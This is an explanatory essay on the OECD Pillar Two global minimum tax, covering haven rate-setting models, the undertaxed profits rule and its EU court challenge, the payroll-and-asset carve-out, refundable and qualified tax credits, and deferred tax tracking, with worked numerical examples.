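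Keeping a low rate for smaller companies may look like an obvious choice, but Haufler and Kato show that it depends on how high the minimum is. In their model, multinationals make their profit in a high-tax country and can shift some of it to havens. Shifting gets more expensive as the share of profit shifted grows. A company therefore shifts to each haven a share equal to

(high-tax country's rate − haven's rate) ÷ cost of shifting

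Large and small companies shift the same share of their profits, so without a minimum tax a haven has no reason to charge them different rates. The haven's revenue is proportional to its rate times the gap between that rate and the high-tax country's, so revenue is highest when the haven's rate is half the other country's. If the high-tax country charges 24 percent, the haven collects the most at 12 percent, where its revenue is 12 × 12 = 144 on an arbitrary scale.

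Suppose a 15 percent minimum applies to large companies. If the haven also charges small companies 15 percent, its revenue from them falls to 15 × 9 = 135. But the high-tax country now loses less profit to the haven, so it can raise its own rate. If it goes up to 25 percent, the haven collects 15 × 10 = 150, more than before. A haven may therefore want to commit to one rate for all companies. With a 20 percent minimum, its revenue from small companies would be only 20 × 4 = 80 if the high-tax country stayed at 24 percent. The high-tax country would have to raise its rate a lot to make up for that, so the haven does better with a lower rate for small companies.

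Using estimates of actual profit shifting, Haufler and Kato find that havens keep a single rate when the minimum is 15 percent but split their rates when it is 16 percent. In an extended version that lets each haven decide for itself, they already split at 15 percent. The real 15 percent minimum is so close to the switching point that either choice seems plausible, and governments have made both. Bulgaria, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates also have split systems, while Cyprus and Gibraltar raised their general rates to 15 percent.

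The model also suggests that the high-tax country gains from the minimum tax and the havens lose, which is hard to reconcile with Cui's view of parent countries. One reason is that Haufler and Kato value a euro of tax revenue more than a euro of private profit. They also assume that every haven has joined, so their model cannot show whether a haven would be better off staying out.

### Taxing a subsidiary for profit made elsewhere

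The undertaxed profits rule is the most disputed of the three charges. In the third case above, a subsidiary had to pay €3.72 million because of profit that other companies in its group made in another country. The subsidiary may never have owned those companies or done business with them. If it made only €2 million itself, the charge would exceed its entire profit. KPMG's *Belgium* (2025) describes a legal challenge to the requirement that Belgian companies pay for low-taxed profit elsewhere in their group, whatever their own financial position.

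Defenders can reply that the country is taxing only its own subsidiary. Cui has serious doubts about the rule's legality but thinks this is the reading that fits the model rules. The rules raise the tax on a local company, usually by denying it deductions, and don't make any foreign company liable. Countries could always do that, and the low-taxed profit elsewhere only determines the amount. Cui also mentions another possible reply, that international tax already tolerates equally thin connections between a country and the profit it taxes. A haven may tax a holding company on profit from around the world even if the company contributes nothing beyond being the registered shareholder.

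The first reply is correct about who pays, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint. The subsidiary still has no control over the foreign profit that determines its bill, whereas the holding company at least owns the subsidiaries whose profit it is taxed on.

The Court of Justice of the EU has been asked to settle the matter for its member states. Bloomberg Tax's *US Business Challenge to Global Tax Sent to EU High Court* (2025) reports that the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce and several US state business groups brought the case in Belgium. On 17 July 2025 the Belgian Constitutional Court decided that it could not itself rule on the charge, because an EU directive requires the charge, and it referred the case to the EU court as Case C-519/25. According to EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Grondwettelijk Hof (Belgium)* (2025), the question concerns Articles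 12 to 14 of the directive, which contain the undertaxed profits rule, and not the other two charges.

The challengers rely on the right to property, the freedom to conduct a business, equal treatment and the principle that a country should tax only what has a connection to its territory. In November 2025 a group of law professors submitted a brief to the court. They argued first, according to the tax news site RegFollower, that the challengers suffer no direct harm. The exemption for US groups may strengthen this objection. Wolters Kluwer's *The reference for a preliminary ruling on the compatibility of the UTPR* raises the possibility that the exemption makes a ruling less likely.

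The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Belgian Constitutional Court asks preliminary questions to CJEU on validity of UTPR*, expected the EU Court of Justice to decide by the end of 2026 and advised companies to keep preparing, because the rule applies until then. Of the 33 countries that have the rule, 22 are EU members. If the court struck it down, EU law would no longer require those 22 to charge it, and more groups could end up in the fourth case, where nobody collects.

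## What the carve-out for payroll and assets rewards

In the €100 million example, the substance carve-out reduced the top-up only slightly because it covered just €7 million of the group's profit. A group with more staff and physical assets in a country can keep paying much less than 15 percent there, so the carve-out gives groups a reason to put real activity in low-taxed countries.

### Which staff and assets count

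The OECD's model rules count salaries, pensions, health insurance and similar benefits as payroll, together with the payroll taxes and social security contributions that the group pays as an employer. Payroll taxes therefore slightly enlarge the carve-out, although they are not covered taxes. Part-time staff count, and so do individual contractors who work under the group's direction, even if a staffing agency employs them. The OECD's commentary on the rules excludes the employees of a company that supplies the group with goods or services, such as a cleaning company hired by a factory.

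The assets include land, buildings, machinery, computers, and deposits of oil or minerals. Leased assets count for the company that uses them, so a group can rent its factory without losing the carve-out. Property that the group holds for sale, rent or investment does not count, and neither do patents, brands or financial assets.

The group values each asset at its cost minus depreciation, averaging the figures for the start and end of the year. According to OECD Pillars' *Substance-Based Income Exclusion*, revaluing a building upwards or selling assets between group companies does not change this value, so a group cannot enlarge its carve-out by selling a factory to its own subsidiary at a high price.

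To count toward the carve-out, staff and assets must be in the same country as the group company that employs or uses them. If an employee spends more than half of their working time there, the company can count all of their pay. Otherwise, it can count only the share that matches their time there, such as 30 percent of the pay of someone who works there 30 percent of the time. The same test applies to assets that move around, such as aircraft.

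### What the deduction is worth

The carve-out is a percentage of payroll plus a percentage of the value of assets. In 2023 the rates were 10% for payroll and 8% for assets, and both will fall to 5% in 2033. In British law, *Transitional relief for substance-based income exclusion* (2023) sets the same yearly rates as the OECD. The last two columns below show how much an extra €1 million of payroll or assets saves a group in a country where it pays no tax.

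| Financial year beginning in | Payroll rate | Asset rate | Top-up saved per €1m of payroll | Top-up saved per €1m of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9.8% | 7.8% | €14,700 | €11,700 |
| 2026 | 9.4% | 7.4% | €14,100 | €11,100 |
| 2028 | 9.0% | 7.0% | €13,500 | €10,500 |
| 2030 | 7.4% | 6.2% | €11,100 | €9,300 |
| 2032 | 5.8% | 5.4% | €8,700 | €8,100 |
| 2033 onwards | 5.0% | 5.0% | €7,500 | €7,500 |

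The carve-out rewards hiring most in countries where a group's tax rate is lowest. In 2026, for example, €1 million of payroll adds €94,000 to the carve-out. If the group pays no tax in the country, this cuts the top-up by 15 percent of that, or €14,100. If it pays 9 percent, the top-up rate is 6 percent and the same payroll saves €5,640. If it pays 15 percent or more, the payroll saves nothing.

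The reward is still small. At the final rate, an employee who costs €50,000 a year saves the group at most €375. Equipment saves more per euro spent because it counts again every year until the company has written it off. A €1 million machine that loses its value evenly over ten years adds €250,000 to the carve-out over its life and saves up to €37,500, compared with €7,500 for the same sum spent on wages. Some of that €37,500 comes years later, so it is worth a little less today. The carve-out favours industries that use a lot of machinery over those that mostly employ people.

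### A floor below 15 percent

Let *t* be the group's effective tax rate in a country before any top-up, *P* its profit there and *S* its carve-out. If *t* is below 15 percent and *S* is no larger than *P*, the total tax as a share of profit is

*t* + (15% − *t*) × (1 − *S*/*P*)

With a local rate of 9 percent and a carve-out of 7 percent of profit, the total tax is 9% + 6% × 0.93, or 14.58 percent of profit. In effect, the group pays the local rate *t* on the profit the carve-out covers and 15 percent on the rest. The total would fall to 12 percent if the carve-out covered half the profit and to 9 percent if it covered all of it. With full coverage in a country with no tax, the group would pay nothing.

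At the final rates, the carve-out covers all of a group's profit when that profit is 5 percent or less of its payroll and assets combined. The group in the example has €140 million in payroll and assets and would need €2 billion to cover its €100 million profit. A hotel company with the same payroll and assets but only €7 million in profit would owe no top-up tax anywhere.

*Empirical evidence on the global minimum tax* (Devereux, Paraknewitz and Simmler, 2023) estimates how much profit the carve-out covers by applying the rules to the 2019 accounts of 43,564 profitable foreign-owned companies in 22 EU countries and the United Kingdom.

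| | First-year rates | Final rates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profit covered, average company | 57% | 41% |
| Share of profit covered, median company | 52% | 28% |
| Share of all companies' combined profit covered | 37% | 23% |
| Lowest possible tax on the combined profit | 9.45% | 11.55% |

The last row assumes that the companies pay no tax except the top-up. The carve-out covers a smaller share of the companies' combined profit than of the average company's profit because the companies with the largest profits tend to have relatively few staff and assets. For about 30 percent of companies, the first-year carve-out was larger than their entire profit.

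These figures probably overstate the effect on the profit that governments worry about most. Devereux and colleagues left out the 5 percent of companies with the highest profit relative to sales, since some of that profit might be untaxed dividends. But a company that collects royalties on a patent also has high profit relative to sales. With every company included, the carve-out covers 26 percent of combined profit at first, which raises the floor to about 11 percent, and 17 percent later, which raises it to about 12.5 percent. On the other hand, the study treats each company separately, while the rules let a group pool its carve-outs within a country, so a subsidiary with more carve-out than profit can shelter another subsidiary's profit there.

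The share of profit that the carve-out covers varies widely among low-tax countries and among industries. At the first-year rates, it covered 46 percent of foreign-owned companies' profit in Hungary, 30 percent in Ireland, 12 percent in Luxembourg and 8 percent in Malta. The average company in accommodation could cover 78 percent of its profit, compared with 61 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in retail, where much of the cost is goods bought from others.

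The same percentages are also the share of top-up revenue that governments give up. If the carve-out covers 23 percent of a group's profit in a country, it removes 23 percent of the top-up there. Devereux and colleagues say their results are comparable to those of Barake, Neef, Chouc and Zucman. That group estimated the lost revenue from country-level data in a 2021 note for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre. The actual loss depends on where the low-taxed profit is. If most of it is in places like Luxembourg and Malta, governments lose far less than an estimate based on the European average.

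### Why exempt real activity at all

The OECD mainly argues that factories and staff are harder to move than patents, so the profit they generate is less likely to be in a country for tax reasons. Exempting a fixed return on them leaves what the commentary calls "excess income", such as income from patents, subject to the tax. *Pillar Two and the U.S.* (Boller, 2023) similarly describes the carve-out as a stand-in for "normal" profit. An EU question-and-answer text on EUbusiness refers more simply to "buildings and people".

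Another reason economists give for sparing normal profit is that taxing it can deter investment. Suppose a group can earn 5 percent on its money elsewhere and is considering a €100 million factory in a country with no corporate tax. If the factory would make €5 million a year, it is only just worth building, and a 15 percent tax of €750,000 would stop it. With the carve-out, the group owes no top-up tax and can go ahead. If the factory would instead make €12 million, the group owes 15 percent of €7 million, or €1.05 million. It still keeps nearly €11 million, more than the €5 million it could earn elsewhere, so the factory remains worth building.

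The minimum tax can still distort investment decisions even with the carve-out, although the OECD concludes in its commentary that the design "avoids any tax induced distortions of investment decisions". A fixed 5 percent will be too low for risky projects and too high when interest rates are very low. Payroll also fits the argument less well than machinery, since a group has little capital tied up in wages. A group choosing between two countries for a very profitable factory will compare the total tax in each, including the tax on excess profit.

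Another problem is that a group that borrows gets the carve-out on top of its interest deduction. If it borrows the whole €100 million at 5 percent, it deducts €5 million of interest when calculating its profit, and the carve-out then exempts another €5 million from the top-up. A factory that earns just enough to pay its interest would add nothing to the group's profit, but it could cut the top-up on the group's other profit in the country by €750,000 a year. Devereux and colleagues found that the carve-out could cover a larger share of profit at companies with more debt. Among companies with a return on equity of 10 to 15 percent, it covered about 60 percent of profit when debt was 40 percent of their financing, and about 70 percent when it was half.

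### What a group gains by moving a factory

The strongest objection to the carve-out is that it rewards groups for moving real jobs to low-tax countries, which may hurt the country they leave more than losing profit on paper would. Suppose a group makes €100 million from a patent held in a country with no tax, where it has no staff or physical assets. It also owns a factory in a country with a 25 percent tax rate. The factory has a payroll of €200 million, assets worth €300 million and a profit of €25 million. If the group moves the factory to the zero-tax country and nothing else changes, its yearly tax falls as follows.

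| | Tax before the move | Tax after the move | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | €6.25m | €0 | €6.25m |
| 15% minimum without a carve-out | €21.25m | €18.75m | €2.5m |
| Pillar Two at the final rates | €21.25m | €15m | €6.25m |
| Pillar Two at the 2026 rates | €21.25m | €12.6m | €8.65m |

A 15 percent minimum without a carve-out would remove more than half of the tax reward for moving the factory. At the final rates, the carve-out restores all of it, because the factory brings €25 million of profit and an equal carve-out. At the 2026 rates, the carve-out is €41 million, and the extra €16 million shelters some of the patent profit. The group then gains more by moving its factory than it would with no minimum tax.

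This result depends on the factory's modest profit. If the factory made €60 million, moving it would save €15 million without a minimum tax and €9.75 million under Pillar Two at the final rates, so the minimum tax would weaken the incentive to move. The group also needs other low-taxed profit in the country to use the spare carve-out. But factories with more carve-out than profit seem fairly common, since 30 percent of companies in the European data are in that position.

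A group might not move for the tax saving alone. At the final rates, the carve-out accounts for €3.75 million of the yearly saving, or 0.75 percent of the factory's payroll and assets. Differences in wages, skills and transport costs can easily be larger. A factory also lasts for decades, so the more generous rates up to 2032 should not affect the decision much.

The minimum tax can also discourage real activity in a low-tax country. A subsidiary there may buy its materials from the group's companies in high-tax countries at artificially low prices, which moves profit to the subsidiary. A 15 percent minimum reduces the tax saved this way, which raises the after-tax cost of the materials for the group. A wholesaler with a small warehouse may lose more from this than it gains from the carve-out, while a factory with many machines and few imported materials is more likely to gain overall.

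### Moving the work or only the paperwork

The group in the factory example actually moves its machines and its workers' jobs to the zero-tax country. The rules permit this even if tax was the reason. The group would gain nothing by having the zero-tax subsidiary employ the workers on paper while they stayed in the high-tax country, because their pay counts only for time spent in the subsidiary's country. It would also gain nothing by transferring ownership of the machines without moving them.

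A small office may satisfy a general anti-abuse rule, but it reduces the top-up tax very little, because the carve-out is proportional to payroll and assets. If the drug company's patent subsidiary, which pays 5 percent on €80 million, hired ten researchers at €100,000 each, its €8 million top-up would fall by €5,000. To avoid the top-up entirely at the final rates, it would need payroll and assets of €1.6 billion.

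A group can enlarge its carve-out with little or no new activity. For example, if an executive who earns €1 million a year works for a subsidiary in a zero-tax country and spends exactly half of their time there, half of their pay counts. If they spend one more day a year there, all of it counts, though at the final rate this saves the group only €3,750. A group can also hire the guards and cleaners whom an outside company used to supply, so that their pay counts even though they do the same work in the same building.

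Buying another company may be worth more. Groups pool their carve-outs within a country, so a group with a lot of low-taxed profit and few staff could buy a local company that has more carve-out than profit. In Austria, Devereux and colleagues found that the first-year carve-out left 64 percent of foreign-owned companies' profit uncovered. If these companies could use the spare carve-out of all profitable companies in the country, the uncovered share would fall to about 45 percent. Across the countries studied, the share of profit covered could rise by around 15 percentage points, or almost 40 percent. The researchers warn that this could lead to takeovers purely for tax purposes. Their estimate is an upper limit of sorts, because they assume that every suitable company is for sale and leave out the cost of buying it. Many of the countries also have tax rates well above 15 percent, where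 a larger carve-out is usually of no use.

### A cheaper way to offer a low rate

The carve-out also changes how much tax a government gives up by keeping its rate low. After the factory moves, the group makes €125 million in the zero-tax country. That country's government would once have given up €18.75 million a year by not charging a 15 percent tax. If it now has a domestic top-up tax, it can keep its ordinary rate at zero and still collect €15 million at the carve-out's final rates, which is the full 15 percent on the €100 million of patent profit. It gives up only €3.75 million, on the €25 million of profit that the carve-out covers.

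This is why Koch and colleagues expect the carve-out to encourage low-tax countries to keep their rates low and add a domestic top-up tax. They also think countries with rates moderately above 15 percent may face pressure to cut them towards the minimum. Devereux, Vella and Wardell-Burrus, in a 2022 policy brief that Devereux and colleagues cite, describe the floor as 15 percent of excess profit, at least when no refundable tax credits are involved. Countries can still compete for factories and staff by cutting the tax on normal profit.

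High-tax countries might compete harder for real investment. Suppose two of them want the same factory. It would owe €10 million a year in tax, but shifting profit elsewhere cuts that by €4 million, so each country would offer a subsidy of up to €6 million a year. If the minimum tax halves the shifting, the factory brings in €8 million, and the two governments may bid the subsidy up to that amount. The winner is then no better off than before, and the group receives the gain from reduced profit shifting. In practice, one country usually suits the factory better and can win without offering the full amount, so governments would probably keep some of the money.

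The carve-out affects which incentives are worth offering. A tax holiday for a patent company leads to a top-up on nearly all of its profit, while the same holiday for a factory with many workers and machines may lead to none. According to *Takeaways from Yesterday's OECD Report on Tax Incentives & Pillar 2* (2022), the OECD advises governments to favour incentives linked to spending over those linked to income. Unlike higher royalties, spending on staff and equipment enlarges the carve-out. Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* points out that the separate cap on qualified tax incentives, agreed in January 2026, also depends on payroll and tangible assets, so companies with little of either may gain little from those incentives.

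## How tax credits pass through the floor

Suppose a group makes €100 million in profit in a country with a 20 percent tax rate, so it owes €20 million. The government gives it a €10 million tax credit for research, and the group pays the remaining €10 million.

Whether the group also owes a top-up depends on whether the government would have paid it the credit in cash if it had owed no tax. Many credits can only reduce a tax bill, so a company that owes no tax gets nothing from them. With a credit like that, the group's effective rate is 10 percent and the top-up is €5 million, leaving aside the carve-out for payroll and assets. With a credit payable in cash, the effective rate is 18.2 percent and there is no top-up.

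The rates differ because an ordinary credit reduces covered taxes, while a qualified refundable tax credit (QRTC) counts as extra income. *Where Credit Is Due* (Boudreau, Junge and colleagues, 2023) explains the rule with the same proportions.

| | No credit | Ordinary credit of €10m | Refundable credit of €10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered taxes | €20m | €10m | €20m |
| GloBE income | €100m | €100m | €110m |
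| Effective tax rate | 20% | 10% | 18.2% |
| Top-up tax | – | €5m | – |
| All tax minus the credit | €20m | €15m | €10m |

### How large a refundable credit can be

Let *t* be the country's tax rate, *P* the group's profit before the credit and *C* a refundable credit that the country does not tax. The group's covered taxes are *t* × *P* and its GloBE income is *P* + *C*. Without a carve-out, the top-up is

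15% × (*P* + *C*) − *t* × *P*

or zero if this comes out negative.

In a country that taxes profit at exactly 15 percent, the formula gives a top-up of 15 percent of the refundable credit, *C*. A group with a €10 million refundable credit owes a €1.5 million top-up and keeps €8.5 million. With an ordinary credit of the same size, it would owe a €10 million top-up and keep none of the credit.

At a tax rate of 20 percent, there is no top-up unless the credit exceeds a third of the group's profit. On a profit of €100 million, the government can pay a credit of €33.3 million, and the effective rate is still €20 million ÷ €133.3 million, or 15 percent. The group owes €20 million in tax, so the government loses €13.3 million on a company that meets the minimum. If the country also taxes the credit at 20 percent, there is no limit, because covered taxes are 20 percent of income however large the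 credit is.

Even a country with no corporate tax can use this method. Suppose it has a domestic top-up tax and pays the group a credit of €17.65 million. The credit counts as income, which brings the group's total to €117.65 million. The country then collects 15 percent of that, also €17.65 million, so the group ends up paying nothing. Vella (2025), in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, concludes that governments can use such credits to bring a group's tax below the floor, "even to zero". Cash grants also count as income and have the same effect.

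A refundable credit can occasionally leave a group worse off than an ordinary one. Suppose a group makes €100 million in a low-tax country, pays €2 million in tax and has a carve-out of €100 million. With an ordinary credit of €1 million, it owes no top-up tax because the carve-out covers all its profit. A refundable credit of €1 million raises its profit to €101 million, which exceeds the carve-out by €1 million, so the group owes about €130,000 in top-up tax.

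### When a credit counts as refundable

The group in the first example never receives cash, because its tax bill is larger than its credit. It still gets the better treatment because other companies could receive cash under the same scheme.

The government must pay any part of the credit that exceeds a company's tax, and must do so within four years of the company meeting the conditions for the credit. Instead of paying cash, it can let the company use the credit against a tax that is not a covered tax. If companies can claim only half of a credit in cash, only that half counts as income. Refunds of overpaid tax do not qualify, nor do credits that shareholders receive for tax their company has paid.

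Refunds must also be a real possibility. Otherwise, a government could call a credit refundable but design it so that no company's credit would ever exceed its tax. The OECD's commentary requires the right to a refund to have "practical significance". Tax authorities judge this for the scheme as a whole, using past data. As Boudreau and colleagues point out, companies may not be able to get those data, so a group may not be sure whether its credit qualifies.

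Some governments let companies sell their tax credits, and the buyer uses them against its own tax. The United States introduced this for several clean-energy credits in 2022. A company that owes no tax can sell such a credit for cash, much as it could collect a refund. In March 2023, Boudreau and colleagues complained that the minimum tax would frustrate the American scheme. Later that year, the OECD extended the better treatment to marketable transferable tax credits (MTTCs), which Koch and colleagues describe as credits that companies can sell under market conditions.

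Another rule covers credits that investors receive through a share in a project, as often happens with low-income housing in the United States. Within limits, these credits neither reduce the investor's covered taxes nor add to its income.

All these tests concern how a company gets its money, and none requires the government to pay it for research or any other particular purpose.

### A grant or a tax cut

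The main defence of the rule is that a refundable credit is a grant paid through the tax system. If a government gave a company €10 million in cash towards a laboratory, the company would record it as income, and few people would say that its tax had fallen. A refundable credit of €10 million for the same laboratory is worth the same amount, whether or not the company makes a profit. *Unpacking Pillar Two*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, gives this as the reason governments decided to treat the two alike. Accounting standards also generally include refundable credits in pre-tax profit. A harsher rule for credits might achieve very little, since governments could switch to grants.

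The US Treasury came to a different conclusion in 2022, when it revised its rules on which foreign taxes American companies can deduct from their US tax. As Boudreau and colleagues describe, it decided that a refundable credit usually reduces the tax a company has paid, unless the company can choose to take the entire credit in cash without first using it against its tax. The Treasury worried that foreign governments would offer credits instead of cutting their rates, with the same economic effect, and thought it would be too hard to find out whether countries with nominally refundable credits actually paid any cash. Under the Treasury's rule, the group in the first example would have paid €10 million in tax, not €20 million.

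I find the comparison with grants fairly convincing, but it leaves open whether a minimum tax should ignore grants.

 

Even with these credits, the minimum tax may still work for governments that mainly wanted to stop profit shifting, provided the credits pay for real spending. A company that only holds a patent has little research or construction to claim for. The tax works less well for governments that wanted to limit tax competition, because a country that charges 20 percent and hands most of it back in credits is competing much as it would with a low rate.

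Critics have mostly focused on tax competition. *Multinationals Need Universal Treatment on Pillar Two Credits*, a 2023 Bloomberg Government commentary, called the rule a "backdoor" for state-sponsored tax avoidance. Devereux and Vella (2023) also concluded that countries could compete below the floor with grants and refundable credits. The escape hatch in *Pillar Two's Built-In Escape Hatch* (Faulhaber 2023) is the carve-out for payroll and assets, which lets some countries keep their rates low. Refundable credits offer a wider escape because they can also offset tax on profit that the carve-out does not cover.

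Boudreau and colleagues, who work for the accounting firm PwC, object that the top-up can cancel an ordinary research credit, even though they think it does no more harm than a refundable one. Governments often have good reasons not to pay credits in cash, such as limiting their cost in any one year and protecting against fraud. American taxpayers carried nearly $110 billion of unused business credits into 2019 because they owed too little tax to use them. Making all such credits refundable would cost the US government an estimated $193 billion over ten years. Limiting the change to large corporations' new credits would still cost about $140 billion. Neither estimate includes the extra claims that cash refunds would encourage.

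### Who checks the credits

The rules forbid a haven from collecting a 15 percent top-up and returning it to the same groups as a credit. If a country provides benefits related to its domestic top-up tax, the tax loses its qualified status, and other countries no longer have to subtract it from their own top-up.

It can be hard to tell whether a benefit is related to the top-up tax. A government may introduce a research credit in the same year as the tax because it wants more research, because it wants to compensate the groups that pay the tax, or both. Nobody can determine the reason from a group's effective rate, so somebody has to look at the credit's purpose and effect.

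Other governments may also have little reason to object. Vella imagines a group that shifts profit into a country that pays generous credits. The country losing the profit thinks the credits should not qualify, but the parent company's country accepts them. The country losing the profit would then have to collect the top-up itself under the undertaxed profits rule, even though the other governments disagree. If it is unwilling to do that, the country paying the credits has a strong incentive to make them more generous.

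### How governments have changed their incentives

Koch and colleagues found that Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore had introduced or redesigned incentives so that they would count as refundable or transferable credits.

Singapore has long attracted companies with reduced rates, investment allowances and special treatment for regional headquarters. It has since added a Refundable Investment Credit and restructured several other credits to meet the refund test. In its 2026 budget, the government said tax incentives would remain important for attracting foreign investment and announced more changes to fit the minimum tax.

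Bermuda paired its new 15 percent tax on large groups with a 2025 law that created several credits. One, mainly for multinational insurers, depends on both employment and spending. Bermuda designed it to qualify as refundable, so an insurer can get some of its tax back while the full 15 percent still counts as covered tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report that Bermuda expects a large increase in revenue. That increase should make the credits easier to afford.

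In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ireland planned more changes to its research credit and its incentives for intellectual property.

Governments have changed their patent boxes much less. Patent boxes tax profit from patents at a reduced rate, so they lower covered taxes and can lead to a top-up. Koch and colleagues compared 32 tax systems and found only limited changes in the reduced rates between 2020 and 2024. Smaller companies can still benefit in full, and so can large groups whose other profit in the country is taxed heavily enough to keep their overall rate there above 15 percent.

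A high-tax country can use the same kind of averaging to win a particular project. Suppose a group already makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 25 percent. If the government exempts a new project that makes €50 million, the group's effective rate is €25 million ÷ €150 million, or 16.7 percent, and it owes no top-up. In a country with no corporate tax where the group has no other business, the same project would lead to a top-up of €7.5 million before any carve-out. Vella notes that giving one taxpayer a special rate may raise constitutional problems.

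Governments can also offer benefits that do not enter the calculation. Koch and colleagues mention lower personal income tax for highly qualified employees and a debate in China about moving incentives into value-added tax and other taxes that Pillar Two does not cover.

### Ordinary credits from 2026

In January 2026 governments agreed to let some ordinary credits through as well. Bloomberg Tax reports that they developed the package at the request of the United States, whose research credit is not refundable. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, a group can add qualified tax incentives (QTIs) back to its covered taxes, up to a cap.

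Suppose the group in the first example has an ordinary research credit of €10 million and a payroll of €100 million. Its cap is 5.5 percent of payroll, or €5.5 million. Its effective rate is now

(€10m + €5.5m) ÷ €100m = 15.5%

and the €5 million top-up disappears. The group still pays only €10 million in tax. The other €5.5 million is tax that it would have paid without the credit. If its payroll were €60 million, the cap would be €3.3 million, the effective rate 13.3 percent and the top-up €1.7 million.

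The cap is normally 5.5 percent of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of tangible assets, whichever is larger. A group can instead choose 1 percent of the value of its tangible assets, excluding land, but the choice binds it for five years. For a machine that loses its value evenly, the two asset-based methods give the same total if it lasts 11 years. The 1 percent method gives a higher total for assets that last longer, such as many buildings and power plants, and it gives more of the benefit in the early years. A group cannot use that method while an asset is new and then switch to depreciation for the same asset.

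Payroll can save a group much more top-up tax through this cap than through the carve-out. In 2026, €1 million of payroll saves at most €14,100 through the carve-out, but it raises the cap by €55,000, and each euro of the cap can save a euro of top-up tax. A group can count the same payroll toward both.

The table compares how much of a €10 million credit a group keeps in a country with a 15 percent tax rate. The group has €100 million of payroll and €100 million of profit before the credit, and the example again leaves out the carve-out.

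| How the credit counts | Top-up tax | Group keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credit outside the new rule | €10m | €0 |
| Ordinary credit as a qualified tax incentive | €4.5m | €5.5m |
| Refundable credit | €1.5m | €8.5m |
| Refundable credit, with €5.5m treated as a qualified tax incentive | €0.7m | €9.3m |

The last row is possible because the OECD lets groups treat part of a refundable or transferable credit as a qualified tax incentive if the credit meets the conditions. They then avoid the 15 percent loss on the amount up to the cap. For this group, a refundable credit is still better than an ordinary one because the cap covers only about half the credit. With a payroll above roughly €155 million, the ordinary credit would be better unless the group also applied this treatment to the refundable one.

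### Which incentives qualify

A qualified tax incentive can be a credit, an extra deduction or an exemption, but its size must depend on what a company spends or on the quantity of physical goods it produces in the country. A credit for each unit of electricity produced can qualify, but a credit based on the value of sales cannot, because the OECD regards it as an incentive based on income. Faster write-offs do not qualify either, since the rules on deferred tax already prevent them from causing a top-up.

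The company must have spent the money or produced the goods before the government settles the amount. Spending from before the incentive existed does not count. The combined tax incentives for an expense cannot be worth more than the expense itself.

An incentive can still remove a group's entire tax bill. In an OECD example, a group makes a profit of 1,500 over two years in a country with a 15 percent rate, and an extra deduction reduces its tax to zero. Without the new rule, it would owe a top-up of 225, which is the whole value of the deduction. With the rule and a high enough cap, it owes nothing.

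Qualified incentives must also be generally available, so a government cannot restrict them to groups above the €750 million threshold or negotiate them privately with one company. As a result, a published tax break may now lead to a smaller top-up than a private deal that cuts tax by the same amount, and tax authorities have to examine how a group got its low rate.

The OECD argues, as it does for the carve-out, that real activity carries less risk of profit shifting. It let governments choose which spending to support because a list of approved purposes would have required difficult and perhaps arbitrary distinctions. The cap is supposed to keep the incentives in proportion to the activity in the country without anyone having to assess each incentive.

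The size of the cap is hard to justify precisely. *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives* (2026) calls its parameters "largely arbitrary" and notes that no impact assessment was published. Vella warned in July 2025 that extending the better treatment to more credits would further weaken the tax's effect on competition. The cap sets a limit that refundable credits lack, but it is high enough to cover a full 15 percent tax for a group whose payroll is about 2.7 times its profit.

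The OECD also recognises that a government could design an incentive that meets the definition but is really meant to offset the minimum tax. It plans to monitor qualified incentives and exclude those that turn out to be benefits related to the tax.

### Tax holidays in poorer countries

Many poorer countries attract investors with tax holidays, which exempt a company's profit for several years. Holidays are simple to run and require no cash. If a factory never makes a profit, the holiday costs the government nothing. With a refundable credit, the government may have to pay within four years even if the factory is still losing money.

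Koch and colleagues report that Vietnam has been exploring other kinds of support because top-up taxes make tax holidays less valuable. They expect many developing countries to struggle to replace holidays with refundable credits, which require money and capable tax offices. The Tax Foundation's *Pillar Two Unintended Consequences* likewise warns of a subsidy contest that not every country can afford.

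Vella thinks the overall effect on these countries is uncertain. Rich countries can offer better infrastructure, more stable government and a more educated workforce, and low taxes were one way for poorer countries to compensate. A country may sensibly give up a lot of corporate tax for a factory that would otherwise go elsewhere, because it gains jobs and other tax revenue. But some of the companies would have come without a tax holiday, and poorer countries also undercut one another. Limiting that competition could leave them with more revenue and much the same investment.

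A country that keeps its tax holidays could use the revenue from a domestic top-up tax to fund roads, ports or training. This would help attract companies without reserving the benefits for those that paid the tax.

The new rule for ordinary credits may help, because it requires no cash refunds. A standard tax holiday does not qualify, since its value depends on profit. A government could instead exempt profit equal to, say, half of what a company spent on its factory. This would give less to companies that make large profits from little spending, but it could still attract manufacturers.

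The payroll-based cap is lower where wages are low. A factory with 1,000 workers earning €40,000 each has a cap of €2.2 million a year. If the factory is in a poorer country and the workers earn €4,000 each, the cap is €220,000. That factory may get a higher cap from one of the asset-based methods. If it has €100 million of new machinery that lasts ten years, its cap is €550,000 under the depreciation method and about €950,000 in the first year under the 1 percent method. The cap under the 1 percent method falls as the machinery ages.

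## How companies can change the measured rate

A group's top-up tax in a country depends on its covered taxes and profit there, which companies are included in the calculation, and whether the group has to do the full calculation. The group has some control over each of these. Even if it gains nothing from replacing a royalty with a loan, it may gain from bringing an expense forward or from recording tax that it will not pay for decades.

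The OECD has responded with guidance that countries have agreed to follow when applying the rules. Much of it consists of transaction rules, which a floor was meant to make less necessary.

### Tax that a group records but does not pay

Deferred tax generally stops counting if a group has not paid it within five years, whatever the reason for the delay. The group therefore has to track which tax is still unpaid, and a large group may own thousands of assets. International Tax Review warned early on that many companies might find it difficult to track every item separately. KPMG (2024) reports that companies told the OECD their accounting systems could not do it. In June 2024, the OECD let them track deferred tax in larger pools.

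Pools take less work but are less exact. A group might have a pool of €10 million in deferred tax, from which it pays €2 million and to which it adds €2 million each year. An inspector who assumes that the group pays its oldest tax first would conclude that it had paid off the original €10 million after five years. But €3 million of that might relate to a brand that the group will never sell, so the tax on it will never come due. The OECD therefore tried to design the pools so that they would not undermine the five-year limit.

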